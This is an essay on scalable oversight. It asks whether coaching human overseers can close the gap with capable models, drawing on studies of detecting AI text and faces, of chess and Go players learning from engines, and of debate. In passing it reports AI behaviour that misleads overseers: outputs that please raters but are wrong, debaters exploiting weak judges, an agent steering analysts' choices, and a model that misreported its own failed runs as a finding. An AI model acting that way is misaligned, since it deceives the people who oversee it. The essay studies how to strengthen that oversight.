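# Can coaching raise human overseers to a capable model's level in judging its outputs?

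## What is coaching an overseer, and what would "the model's level" mean?

An overseer is a person who judges an AI model's outputs, such as answers, summaries, code or plans, to train the model, correct it or decide whether to act on what it produces. In coaching, the overseer repeatedly practices this by assessing an output, seeing the right answer and then reviewing past mistakes. Models now do some tasks better than the people who check them, and it is an open question how much of that gap coaching can close.

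In training, people rate outputs and the training process adjusts the model towards whatever earns high ratings. An error that the raters overlook does extra damage because the model learns from it. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes how a model can come to write things that please its raters but are wrong in ways they keep missing. Correction is more familiar, as when a programmer reads generated code and sends it back. Deciding whether to act on a model's work is the least defined of these jobs and perhaps the easiest to do badly. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researchers randomly assigned the agent to favour one option, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. This suggests that the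 analysts left much of the deciding to the agent, though 86% is not an error rate, because such calls often have more than one reasonable answer.

Judging outputs gets harder as models improve. Huyen observes in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that most people can tell when a first-grader's sums are wrong, but few can do the same for doctoral-level mathematics. Checking can also take more effort. A gibberish summary of a book is obviously bad, but the checker may have to read the book to judge a coherent one. Professional evaluators also face growing difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing organisation METR, describes models' abilities in AI research as growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

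Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep human judgment of AI reliable as models become more capable than their overseers. Many of these methods change what the overseer sees, for example by adding a model's critique of the output or a debate between two models. Coaching, which trains the overseer, is easy to combine with these methods because someone still has to judge the critique or the debate.

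### Producing an answer and judging one

An overseer does not need to be able to do what the model does. Filling in a hard sudoku can take an hour, but checking a finished grid takes a couple of minutes and no talent, because anyone can look for repeated digits in the rows, columns and boxes. Other answers take about as much work to check as to produce. If a friend says that a jar holds 1,312 coins, the only sure check is to tip them out and count again.

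Model outputs fall all along this range. Code that comes with tests is close to the sudoku, since an overseer can run it and see whether it returns the right result. Huyen's book summary is close to the jar. Chess is harder to place because, as Huyen points out, it is easier to see who won a game than to assess the strength of a single move. Similarly, people who oversee a long piece of work by a model often have to decide whether to approve a step before they can see the result.

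Coaching presumably helps most when an output's faults leave signs that people can plausibly learn to spot, such as a citation that does not support its sentence or a total that cannot follow from the table above it. Where a mechanical check exists, overseers don't need this training. Where checking an output takes as much work as producing it, an overseer who lacks the model's ability has to acquire that ability, which is a lot to expect from practice at judging.

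### The coaching loop

One round of coaching runs as follows.

1. The overseer studies an output and judges it, for instance as right or wrong, or as better or worse than a rival output.
2. The overseer states a confidence in that judgment, such as 70%.
3. The overseer sees the ground truth, which is the right answer, known independently of both the overseer and the model.
4. The overseer reviews any judgment that was wrong, or right for a bad reason, and tries to name what misled them.
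5. The overseer takes a fresh output and tries again.

Overseers have to state their confidence before they see the answer, since people who already know how something turned out tend to remember having been surer of it. It matters even more that the ground truth is independent of the model, because practicing with the model's own answer key would teach overseers to agree with the model. Where nobody knows the right answer, the loop can't get past the third step. Without the review, the exercise would be a quiz rather than coaching. The fresh output is needed because an overseer who improves on outputs already seen may have learned only those outputs.

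Practicing on a model's outputs is like working through old exam papers. The outputs are fixed, with whatever faults the model happened to leave in them, and the overseer can study them slowly and in any order. In practice against a model, the overseer faces a program that plays or argues to win. A chess program exploits a weak move, and a model defending a false answer will tend to produce persuasive arguments if its training rewarded it for persuading judges.

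Practicing on old outputs probably prepares overseers well for ordinary slips, while practicing against an opponent probably prepares them better for errors that survived the model's training because people found them convincing. It is far from obvious that skill at catching one kind of error carries over to the other.

### Measuring the gain

Accuracy is the share of judgments that are right. On yes-or-no questions with evenly split answers, guessing yields 50% on average, so an accuracy of 60% is only 10 percentage points better than guessing.

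Calibration is the match between how confident a judge is and how often the judge is right. If an overseer makes 50 judgments at 90% confidence and gets 35 of them (70%) right, the overseer is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Better calibration helps even when accuracy doesn't improve, because a calibrated overseer knows which outputs to pass to someone else. But it can't replace accuracy. If half the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are "yes", a person who gives every question a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no help in telling which answers are which.

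Both figures should appear alongside the time spent per judgment. If coached overseers do better only because they now spend three times as long on each output, they have learned patience. That is useful, but telling them to take longer might have achieved it with less effort.

To compare experiments with different starting points, it helps to express the gain as a fraction of the distance still to go:

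share of the gap closed = (after − before) / (target − before)

Suppose overseers judge 60% of outputs correctly before coaching and 70% after it, and the target is the model's own accuracy of 90%. They have closed a third of the gap, or 10 points out of 30. If a new model that scores 95% on the same outputs becomes the target, the share falls to 10 points out of 35, or 29%, even though the overseers are as accurate as before. The share of the gap closed therefore means little unless it is reported with the target model and the date.

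OpenAI's 2022 experiment is a real example, though people received help rather than coaching. They read summaries in which human writers had deliberately put important but subtle flaws. Unaided readers spotted the intended flaw 27% of the time, and readers who saw eight critiques written by a model spotted it 45% of the time. If the target is to catch every such flaw, the critiques closed about a quarter of the gap (18 of 73 points). The unaided figure is more sobering, since evaluating such a summary takes only about ten minutes and OpenAI did not consider the task difficult. The improvement from critiques also depends on having them available, whereas coaching, if it works, makes people better at finding flaws on their own.

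### Three things "the model's level" could mean

"The model's level" could mean judging outputs as accurately as the model does, measured by having the person and the model grade the same outputs. It could mean reliably catching the model's errors, which is naturally measured by the detection rate, the share of the faulty outputs an overseer reviews that they recognise as faulty. Or it could mean doing either of these at the model's speed.

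A judge's accuracy can differ widely from its detection rate, the share of wrong answers it flags. If a model answers 100 questions, gets 90 right and approves all its own answers when asked to grade them, its accuracy as a judge is 90% but its detection rate is zero. Suppose a coached overseer reviews the same answers and flags 7 of the 10 wrong ones, along with 13 of the right ones. The overseer has judged only 84 answers correctly but is far more useful than the model, because 7 errors that would have gone through now get a second look, although 13 right answers are held up unnecessarily. An overseer who flagged every answer would have a perfect detection rate but be worthless, so detection rates need to be reported alongside false alarms.

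The overseer in this example is valuable because they make mistakes on different answers from the model. So an overseer can be useful despite being less accurate than the model, and one who matches its accuracy can add nothing if they are wrong about exactly the same answers.

Speed is the hardest of the three to match. According to Huyen, an AI judge can assess a book summary in seconds, while a human evaluator who has to read the book may need hours. Practice might cut a person's time by half or more, but it will not cut hours to seconds. Even a fast overseer may see only a small part of what a model produces.

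### Where the question comes from

The idea of training people for this work goes back at least to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), in which Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued that the field was studying machine learning and neglecting the humans whose answers the machines learn from. They focused on debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. The debaters are rewarded only for winning, so the training favors honest argument only if the judge can tell it from dishonest argument. A judge who couldn't find the answer alone can still do this by following the argument, checking a few facts and noticing when one side fails to address the other's point.

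Irving and Askell listed seven open questions about such judges. They asked how good people are by default, whether good judges can be told from bad ones, and whether the ability carries over from one subject to another. They also asked whether training can make people better at it, and which kind: practice, peer review, formal work on the structure of arguments, or tournaments. The remaining questions were which sorts of question people answer well, what rules might make a debate easier to judge, and how people might combine in teams. For coaching, carry-over may matter as much as training itself, because overseers can practise only on questions somebody can already answer, and the hope is to use them on questions nobody can.

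Irving and Askell based their optimism on evidence from forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had identified amateur "superforecasters" who predicted world events better than many professionals and kept doing so for years. Their skill was traceable to particular habits of thought and improved with careful practice. Among forecasters in general, brief training in probability still showed benefits one to two years later. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could likewise find, train or assemble "superjudges". The forecasting results give reason to hope that training would help judges, but they provide little evidence about how judges would handle debaters trained to win them over, who will adapt to a judge's weaknesses in a way that world events don't adapt to a forecaster's.

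They also guessed that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability. It would expose biases and add to a strong judge's reasoning power, but with a weak judge it would reward the debater who best exploits the weakness. Irving and Askell called this only an intuition. The zone between success and failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. If the guess is right, the share of the gap that coaching closes is a poor guide to its value, because closing a third of the gap might lift judges above the threshold or leave them as exploitable as before.

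Language models in 2019 could not hold a real debate, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people in all the roles and questions whose answers the experimenters knew. They had already tried a few informally. In one, on theoretical computer science, a layperson who was present for the whole debate believed the liar because he or she had misunderstood the question, which the honest debater never noticed. In the next debate, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them picked the honest side. Two informal debates are weak evidence, but the result improved after a change in procedure, without any training for the judges. An experiment on coaching therefore has to keep the procedure fixed to show that the judges themselves improved.

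### Where people and models stand now

On some work, people are still better judges than models, even without coaching. The research group Epoch AI has been testing whether models can do its staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the round published in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from graphic design to planning research, with about the context a new employee would get, one attempt each and no human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models met 65% of the items on Epoch's grading rubric, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output had a person submitted it.

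One of the failures is a good example of what overseers face. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' capabilities. A reader without experience of such experiments could easily have believed it.

The next round came in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Judging real work takes more effort than running a standard benchmark, as Hong and colleagues note, but it can reveal shortcomings that a benchmark score doesn't show.

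Models that act as judges tend to favour their own answers. Huyen cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 favoured its own answers with a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 with a 25% higher one. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models, by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this preference and could make it worse. A model's level as a judge of its own work may therefore be well below its level as a producer, and an overseer who only matched the model as a judge would have achieved little.

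Epoch's graders had an advantage over most overseers because they knew the tasks from daily work and were applying their own employer's standard. But they had no answer key beyond their own expertise, so the comparison can't show how often they were wrong. Their judgment is also already needed on fewer of the easy tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

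## Does feedback help people recognise what a model has made?

Epoch's graders had no answer key, and most attempts to test overseers have the same problem. Tests of whether people can recognise a model's work avoid it, because the experimenter who assembles the texts or pictures knows which ones came from a model. New items are also very easy to produce. This makes the task convenient for testing whether people learn from feedback, although an overseer usually knows where an output came from and wants to know whether it is right.

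Untrained people are poor at recognising what a model has made. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026 and found that accuracy was mostly near chance. Text was the hardest to recognise, with only two of 24 estimates reliably above 50%, compared with three of seven for images and all three for voices. Some of the text studies had fewer than ten raters, so real skill may have gone undetected in a few of them.

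### Seventeen pairs of Czech texts

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of feedback, in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. They showed 254 native Czech speakers pairs of short texts and asked which one a person had written. To make each pair, they gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of a passage from a varied corpus of Czech writing and had it continue in the same style. They then paired about 100 words of the continuation with about 100 words of what the human author had written next, so the two texts matched in topic and roughly in style.

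Each participant judged 17 scored pairs and three unscored attention-check pairs. For every pair, they also rated their confidence on a seven-point scale and said which text was easier to read. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the right answer after each pair or to learn their results only at the end. Nobody explained the answers or suggested what to look for, so the experiment tested the coaching loop without guided review.

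People who got feedback were right 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 62.4% to 67.8%), compared with 55.4% (52.0% to 58.7%) for those who didn't. With perfect accuracy as the target, feedback closed 9.7 of 44.6 percentage points, or about 22% of the gap. The "before" figure comes from different people, but the comparison is fair because people were randomly assigned to the two groups. The 65.1% understates how well people were doing by the end, because it averages the whole session, including the first pair, when feedback could not yet have helped.

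The reported slope gives a rough idea of the end point. In the feedback group, the log-odds of a right answer rose by 0.053 per trial (0.027 to 0.079), while the other group showed no significant change. Log-odds are defined as

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the chance of being right, so adding 0.053 multiplies the odds by about 1.054. Between the first and the seventeenth scored pair there are 16 such steps, which together multiply the odds by about 2.3. If the middle of the session sits at the group's average of 65.1%, accuracy climbs from about 55% on the first pair to about 74% on the last. The starting figure is reassuringly close to what the other group scored throughout. Measured at the last pair, feedback had closed about 40% of the gap.

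This estimate is imprecise. With the shallowest slope in the confidence interval, accuracy rises only from 60% to 70%, and with the steepest it rises from 50% to 78%. The raw results also vary a lot from pair to pair, and the feedback group is consistently ahead only in the second half.

A slope from 17 trials is weak evidence of how accurate people would be by the hundredth. Continued at the same rate, it reaches 94% at pair 50 and 99.6% at pair 100, and by pair 200 it implies one mistake in about 46,000 judgments. Nobody could do that with 100-word snippets, some of which presumably contain no clue at all. A straight line in log-odds has no ceiling short of perfection, whereas a learner can drop a false belief only once and then has to find subtler clues. People also get tired. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports that accuracy on news items rose over the first 15 to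 20 judgments and declined after about 30, as readers increasingly defaulted to calling items fake. The turning point is uncertain, since the median participant judged only 12 items. The paper's totals are also inconsistent, because it reports 2,318 judgments, but 1,054 people judging at least five items each would have made over 5,000.

### Confidence that pointed the wrong way

Feedback also changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, which may matter more to an overseer. Both groups in Milička and colleagues' experiment were about equally confident on average (4.2 and 4.3 out of 7), but people without feedback did worst when they were most confident. At the top of the scale, they were right less than half the time. An overseer with this pattern would refer easy cases to a colleague but approve bad outputs without asking for help.

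In the feedback group this inversion disappeared, and people who gave high confidence were right more often. But this positive link between confidence and accuracy was not statistically significant once the analysis took other factors into account, so the evidence that their confidence had become informative is weaker than the evidence that the inversion had disappeared.

Many of the mistakes arose because people tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one, even though they found GPT-4o's text easier to read in roughly 70% of pairs. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were nearly eight times higher when the human text was the more readable one. With feedback, they were still more than three times higher, so feedback had weakened the belief but not removed it.

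A few people in the no-feedback group were wrong almost every time. To score that far below chance, a person has to be able to tell the texts apart but have the labels reversed. Being shown a few correct answers might have been enough to make these people good judges. Some of the average gain from feedback may therefore have come from people learning which label went with a difference they could already see. That is useful, but it is easier than learning to see a new difference, and the gains probably stop sooner.

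### Written cues, examples and pairs

In an older experiment, Clark, August and colleagues (2021, *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*) compared ways of giving instruction. They first tested untrained crowd workers on stories, news articles and recipes. The workers could tell GPT-2's output from human writing 57.9% of the time, but with the newer GPT-3 the figure was 49.9%, no better than chance. The researchers then briefly trained 1,170 new people, each of whom judged five texts after the training.

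Some participants read advice to watch for repetition and factual errors and to be wary of relying on grammar, spelling and style. Others guessed the source of three example texts, seeing the answer and a short explanation after each guess. The rest did the same with three pairs, each containing a human text and a GPT-3 text written from the same prompt.

Accuracy was 52% after written cues, 55% after examples and 53% after pairs. Only the examples produced a statistically significant gain, which closed about a tenth of the gap to perfect accuracy. That gain is fragile, because it was not significant for stories, news or recipes when each was analysed separately. The pairs did no better than single examples, although people read twice as much training material.

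The examples did change how people read. The share of their stated reasons that concerned a text's content doubled, from about 25% to 50%, and they mentioned its form less. People who had seen examples also chose "definitely human" or "definitely machine" in about 65% of their answers, compared with about 50% among the untrained, although their accuracy was only five points higher. Three examples may be enough to make people feel trained. Milička and colleagues' participants had more than five times as many chances to be proved wrong, and on average they were no more confident than people without feedback. The two experiments differ in model, language and format, so the number of examples may not explain the difference in confidence.

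### Frequent users who needed no feedback

Some people are very good at recognising machine-written text without any training in the experiment. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge whether English non-fiction articles were machine-written, as half of them were, and to explain each verdict in a paragraph. Four of the nine rarely or never used language models for writing. They caught 56.7% of the machine-written articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, and they rated their own confidence 4 out of 5. The other five frequently used models for writing or editing. They caught 92.7% of the same machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones.

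These five judged 300 articles in all, written by people or by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-Pro, an OpenAI reasoning model released during the study. Some of the machine-written articles had been paraphrased or "humanised" (rewritten to escape detection). By majority vote, they identified 149 of the 150 machine-written articles and flagged none of the 150 human ones.

Russell and colleagues ran the same articles through automatic detectors. The table shows each detector's results on the plain GPT-4o articles and the humanised o1-Pro articles, and its false alarms across all the human-written articles.

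| Judge | GPT-4o articles caught | Humanised o1-Pro articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five frequent users | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Pangram Humanizers | 100% | 96.7% | 2.7% |
| Pangram | 100% | 90.0% | 2.0% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 46.7% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars (set for accuracy) | 100% | 6.7% | 1.3% |

Every detector tested was perfect on the easy batch, but only the two versions of Pangram, a commercial product, still did well on the hard one. The people did at least as well as the best software, a rare case of human judges matching a machine on a task both can do.

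However, the five readers behind the vote varied widely in accuracy. Four of them caught between 88% and 97% of the machine-written articles overall. The fifth had done well on GPT-4o and Claude but caught only 16.7% of the plain o1-Pro articles and none of the humanised ones, partly because this reader put too much weight on informality. A reader who works alone and gets no feedback has no way of discovering that they are missing so many.

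We can't conclude that feedback is unnecessary, because a person who edits ChatGPT's drafts every day knows where each draft came from and so has already seen many labelled examples. The five experienced readers had learned which words models overuse, such as "crucial" and "vibrant". The inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word, and they expected people to write more grammatically than models, when the reverse is true.

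Yet Milička and colleagues found that people who used AI more often did no better in their experiment. The results may differ because their question covered any use of language models, while the five freelancers used them specifically to write, and because the freelancers read whole articles instead of 100-word fragments. The freelancers also weren't randomly assigned to years of editing. The researchers who recruited them looked for people who resembled their first top performer, and people who edit for a living may simply be closer readers.

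### Training on AI-made faces

Experiments with faces test whether these findings hold outside language. Untrained people often score below chance at telling generated faces from real ones, because generated faces tend to be more regular and typical, and people mistake this for a sign that a face is real.

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested 664 people on faces from the image generator StyleGAN3. Of these, 283 were "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces. Training took about five minutes. People saw examples of telltale flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, then judged ten faces with feedback and looked at the flaws again.

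People with typical ability spotted 31% of the generated faces without training and 51% with it. Super-recognisers went from 41% to 64%. These gains partly reflect a greater willingness to call faces fake, because untrained participants leaned towards answering "real" and training removed that leaning. Gray and colleagues therefore also report sensitivity, or d′, which measures the ability to tell generated faces from real ones separately from the willingness to call them fake. Zero means guessing, and a negative value means being systematically wrong. For typical people, d′ rose from −0.49 to −0.07. A judge with those values and no leaning either way would go from about 40% right to about 49%.

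A second experiment avoided the problem by showing a real and a generated face side by side. Typical people scored 42% without training and 48% with it, while super-recognisers scored 54% and 64%. These gains close about 10% and 22% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Five minutes of training therefore brought typical people up to about the level of guessing. In the first experiment, trained typical people took about 3.0 seconds per face, compared with 1.6 for untrained ones, so part of the improvement may come from taking longer. The trained and untrained groups were separate samples, and nobody was retested later.

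Two studies from 2026 report better results. University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes DISCERN-AI, a 15-to-20-minute session that teaches people which impressions are useful and which mislead them. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, which covers four experiments with 661 people, reports that the session combines this instruction with learning from examples. People's accuracy rose from below chance to above it. A shortened version still had an effect 20 days later, which is the best evidence among these studies that such training lasts. But computer models trained on the same cues reached 94% accuracy, better than the trainees, so people did not use all the information in the cues.

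*Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. In it, 45 people rated faces on six qualities, including symmetry, memorability and expressiveness. Dawel, Mah and colleagues explain in *People can learn to spot AI faces* that participants saw around 100 faces and were told which were generated, but had to work out for themselves how the qualities differed between real and generated faces. Before training, they picked the generated face out of three 40% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. After about an hour of training, they scored 80% on faces they had never seen, closing two-thirds of the gap to a perfect score. Every participant improved, and their confidence matched their accuracy only after the training. People who took the test twice without training did not show the same gain, and a Canadian laboratory got equally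 strong results.

Dawel and colleagues used the same generator as Gray and colleagues, so the generator can't explain the difference in their results. Dawel's participants saw about ten times as many labelled faces as Gray's, and attended to overall impressions instead of flaws. Either could be the reason. An experiment that varied the two separately would be more useful to people designing a course for overseers than another demonstration that training works.

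All three training programmes used some version of StyleGAN (DISCERN-AI used the older StyleGAN2), so it is unclear whether the gains carry over to other generators. One study in Ramos' review gives some reason for doubt, because untrained people identified 63.7% of AI-made pictures of landscapes and buildings overall but only 29% of those from one generator, FLUX.1-dev. Learned cues can also go out of date when models change.

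### Who made it and whether it is right

None of these experiments measured whether people can tell a correct output from a faulty one. Milička and colleagues' prompt even told GPT-4o that the text need not be factually correct so long as the style fitted. A participant could score 100% at telling human from AI text without noticing a single false statement, and the human text could itself be full of errors.

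A news story can be true or false whether a person or a machine wrote it. Loth and colleagues designed their study around this, using real and fake news from both sources and asking for separate ratings of origin and truth. As they point out, a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation, but a test that offers only "real" or "fake" wrongly groups it with misinformation.

An overseer usually knows before starting work that a model wrote the output. If a model produces 100 answers and 10 are wrong, a perfect detector of machine writing will label all 100 as the model's, which doesn't help the overseer find the 10. Russell and colleagues' readers recognised machine-written articles by their overused words and tidy structure, but those features probably appear in both good and bad answers.

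Skill at spotting a model's style could even make an overseer a worse judge of its answers. An overseer who learns to associate polish with machines may start to distrust polished answers, including the right ones. Trusting polished answers that are wrong is at least as likely. In several of the studies that Ramos reviewed, evaluators thought the AI-written documents were better than the human ones. Clark and colleagues found that untrained readers mostly judged form, while the errors of fluent models tend to be in the content, where a superficial reader won't find them. They recommended asking people how useful a text is instead of how human it seems.

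The way people learned to recognise authorship might carry over to finding errors. Labelled examples helped more than written advice in the one direct comparison, and people without feedback could be confident but wrong. There is no obvious reason why either finding should apply only to authorship. The gains may be smaller for finding errors, however. A generator leaves much the same traces on everything it makes, so each labelled example helps people judge the next item. A wrong citation has little in common with a faulty proof or an omitted side effect, so an overseer who has learned to catch one may be no better at catching the others. The labels also take much more work to produce, because somebody has to find the error before marking an answer as wrong.

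## Has practice against superhuman game programs closed the gap?

The longest of those courses took about an hour, whereas chess and Go players have practised for years with programs that are now far stronger than any person and can rate a move within seconds. Games are also the best-documented case of people learning from a superhuman model. Archives hold complete records of professional games going back decades, so researchers can compare play before and after strong programs became available. As Choi, Kang and colleagues point out in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023), professional Go players may not consult a program during a match, so any improvement in their match play has to be their own.

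### How engine review works

A game program, which players call an engine, gives every position a score. In modern Go programs the score is the player's probability of winning. The cost of a move is then

loss = win probability after the program's best move − win probability after the move played

If the best move would leave a player with a 54% chance of winning and the player's own move leaves 41%, the player's move lowers that chance by 13 percentage points. After a game, the player finds the moves that lowered it most, sees what the program would have played instead, and follows the program's replies to work out why each move was bad.

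This is close to the coaching loop, except that players don't state how confident they are. The program also gives no reasons for its scores, so players have to infer the reasons from the moves that follow.

The program also supplies the scores used to judge players' moves, which would normally be a serious flaw. It is tolerable in chess and Go because game results provide an independent check. A program whose scores were badly wrong would choose bad moves and lose. Before strong programs existed, Go professionals learned from books, old games and group discussions, and they could rarely quantify how much a move had hurt a player's position.

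### What a rating gap means

Chess and Go players measure strength with Elo ratings, which convert a difference in rating into an expected score. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. For the weaker side,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

At a rating gap of 750 points, the weaker player's expected score is about 1.3%. Over 100 games, that could mean two or three draws and no wins. If practice adds 100 points to the weaker player's rating, closing 13% of the gap, the expected score rises to about 2.3% and the player still loses nearly every game.

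The real gap in chess may be even larger. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen first in December, with 2804 points. In May, CCRL (2026), which rates programs by playing them against each other, put Stockfish 17.1 at 3792. If these ratings are taken at face value, the gap is 988 points, and Carlsen would expect to score about one point in every 300 games. If his rating were 100 points higher, he would expect about one point in every 170.

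These figures are only a rough guide, because a rating measures strength relative to the other players in the same pool. Carlsen's rating comes from games against people, and Stockfish's comes from fast games against other programs. The newer Stockfish 18 is rated 4103, 311 points above its predecessor, but on CCRL's separate list for Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start on shuffled squares, so the difference doesn't measure improvement at ordinary chess.

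Ratings are also a poor measure of whether people as a whole have improved. Carlsen's rating is at its lowest since November 2010, but he could be playing better than he did then if his rivals have all learned from programs. Scoring everyone's moves with the same program avoids this problem.

### Chess computers as practice partners

The first chess computers on sale were weaker than the best players, but they were always available for a game. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, used data on over 20,000 players and over 500,000 tournament games to test whether practising with them helped. Western Europeans could buy the computers from the late 1970s, but Soviet players could not until about 1989, which INSEAD Knowledge's *Mastering the Game* attributes to microchip shortages. This difference in timing makes it possible to separate the effect of the computers from any general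 improvement in chess, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

Access to a computer improved people's results, mainly by making up for a shortage of human practice partners. According to Choi and colleagues, the players who benefited had started out weaker and had few chances to train. This is good evidence that practice helps, but it can't show how much people learn from a program that outplays all of them.

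The computers were also an imperfect substitute for people. Gaessler and Piezunka found that players who trained with them did not learn to exploit typically human mistakes, because the computers didn't make them. Similarly, an overseer who practises against a single model may get good at catching that model's errors but remain poor at catching those of its successor.

### Go after AlphaGo

Go is a better test because strong programs arrived suddenly. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and within about a year players could use programs of similar strength at home.

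Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo, a superhuman program, to score 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021. They compared each of the first 60 moves of every game with the best move available. The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose markedly after 2016 and 2017.

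Players also began to play novel moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues defined a game's novel move as the first one to produce a sequence that no earlier game in their data contained. Before strong programs appeared, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index. Afterwards the difference was 0.09 points, because novel moves had improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

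Players might simply have memorised the programs' favourite openings, but three further results make it unlikely that this was the whole story:

- About 40% of all human moves matched the program's first choice. When the researchers left these out, the remaining moves still showed the improvement.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence never seen before, yet moves 21 to 50 also got better.
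- Players improved at replying to opponents who had just departed from the program's best line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

It appears that players learned something they could apply to new positions, as overseers would need to do with new outputs.

Choi and colleagues studied a shorter period in more detail, analysing 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from the first 30 moves of games played from 2015 to 2019. They compared play before and after February 2017, when an update made Leela the first publicly available program to surpass the best players. Before then, players' moves gave them a win probability that was on average 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move would have. Afterwards this gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Players also made fewer large errors, and their worst mistake in each game was smaller.

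Neither study had a group of players without access to the programs, so something else that changed around 2017 could have contributed. Choi and colleagues partly address this by comparing age groups. Players under 27, who were probably keener users of the programs, improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. The timing of the improvement is also hard to explain in any other way, especially after 66 years of little change.

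The scoring is a more awkward problem because Leela Zero, which graded the moves, belongs to the same family as the programs players trained with. A player who merely picked up its style of play would get a higher grade. Choi and colleagues found that better moves by this measure led to more wins, but those wins were against other people.

Closing 30% of the gap per move would not make a professional competitive with the program. If a player starts with an even chance and the opponent makes no mistakes, fifteen moves at the old average loss would reduce the player's chance of winning to about 13%, and fifteen at the new average would reduce it to about 24%, with most of the game still to play. This is only a rough estimate, since losses tend to shrink once a game is nearly lost. Choi and colleagues put the best humans at an Elo rating of around 3,800 and recent programs far above 4,000, and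 they think even top professionals have no chance of winning.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for ideas that the program had learned and people lacked, and tried to teach those ideas directly. In ordinary engine review, by contrast, players study whatever mistakes come up.

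The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones it had considered. They called these patterns concepts. To check that a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions illustrating it and tested whether that version then did better on new positions. They also dropped concepts that they could explain as well using human games as using AlphaZero's. The positions illustrating the remaining concepts became puzzles.

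Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, first tried a set of puzzles without help. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, with no verbal explanation and no label for the concept involved. Finally, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The puzzles were randomly assigned to come before or after the teaching.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
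|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

If the target is to find AlphaZero's move every time, the teaching closed about 29% of the gap. This is close to the figure for Go, probably by coincidence. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. If the concepts are independent, the counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

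The bigger weakness is that the experiment had no control group, such as grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the final test. The researchers ran this comparison only on the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from randomly chosen positions. The grandmasters may therefore have learned only that the natural-looking move was usually wrong in these puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

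### Is judging a move easier than finding it?

All of these studies measured how well people find good moves, but an overseer has to judge a move that someone else has found. Judging is sometimes far easier. For example, a forced checkmate in five moves can be very hard to spot, but a competent player can check it line by line once someone points it out.

Other moves give a judge much less evidence. In one of the AlphaZero puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it somewhere else first, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, so a few moves later White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still come out ahead. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. Someone who sees only the first bishop move has to find the rest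 of the plan to tell that the move is better, which makes judging it as hard as playing it.

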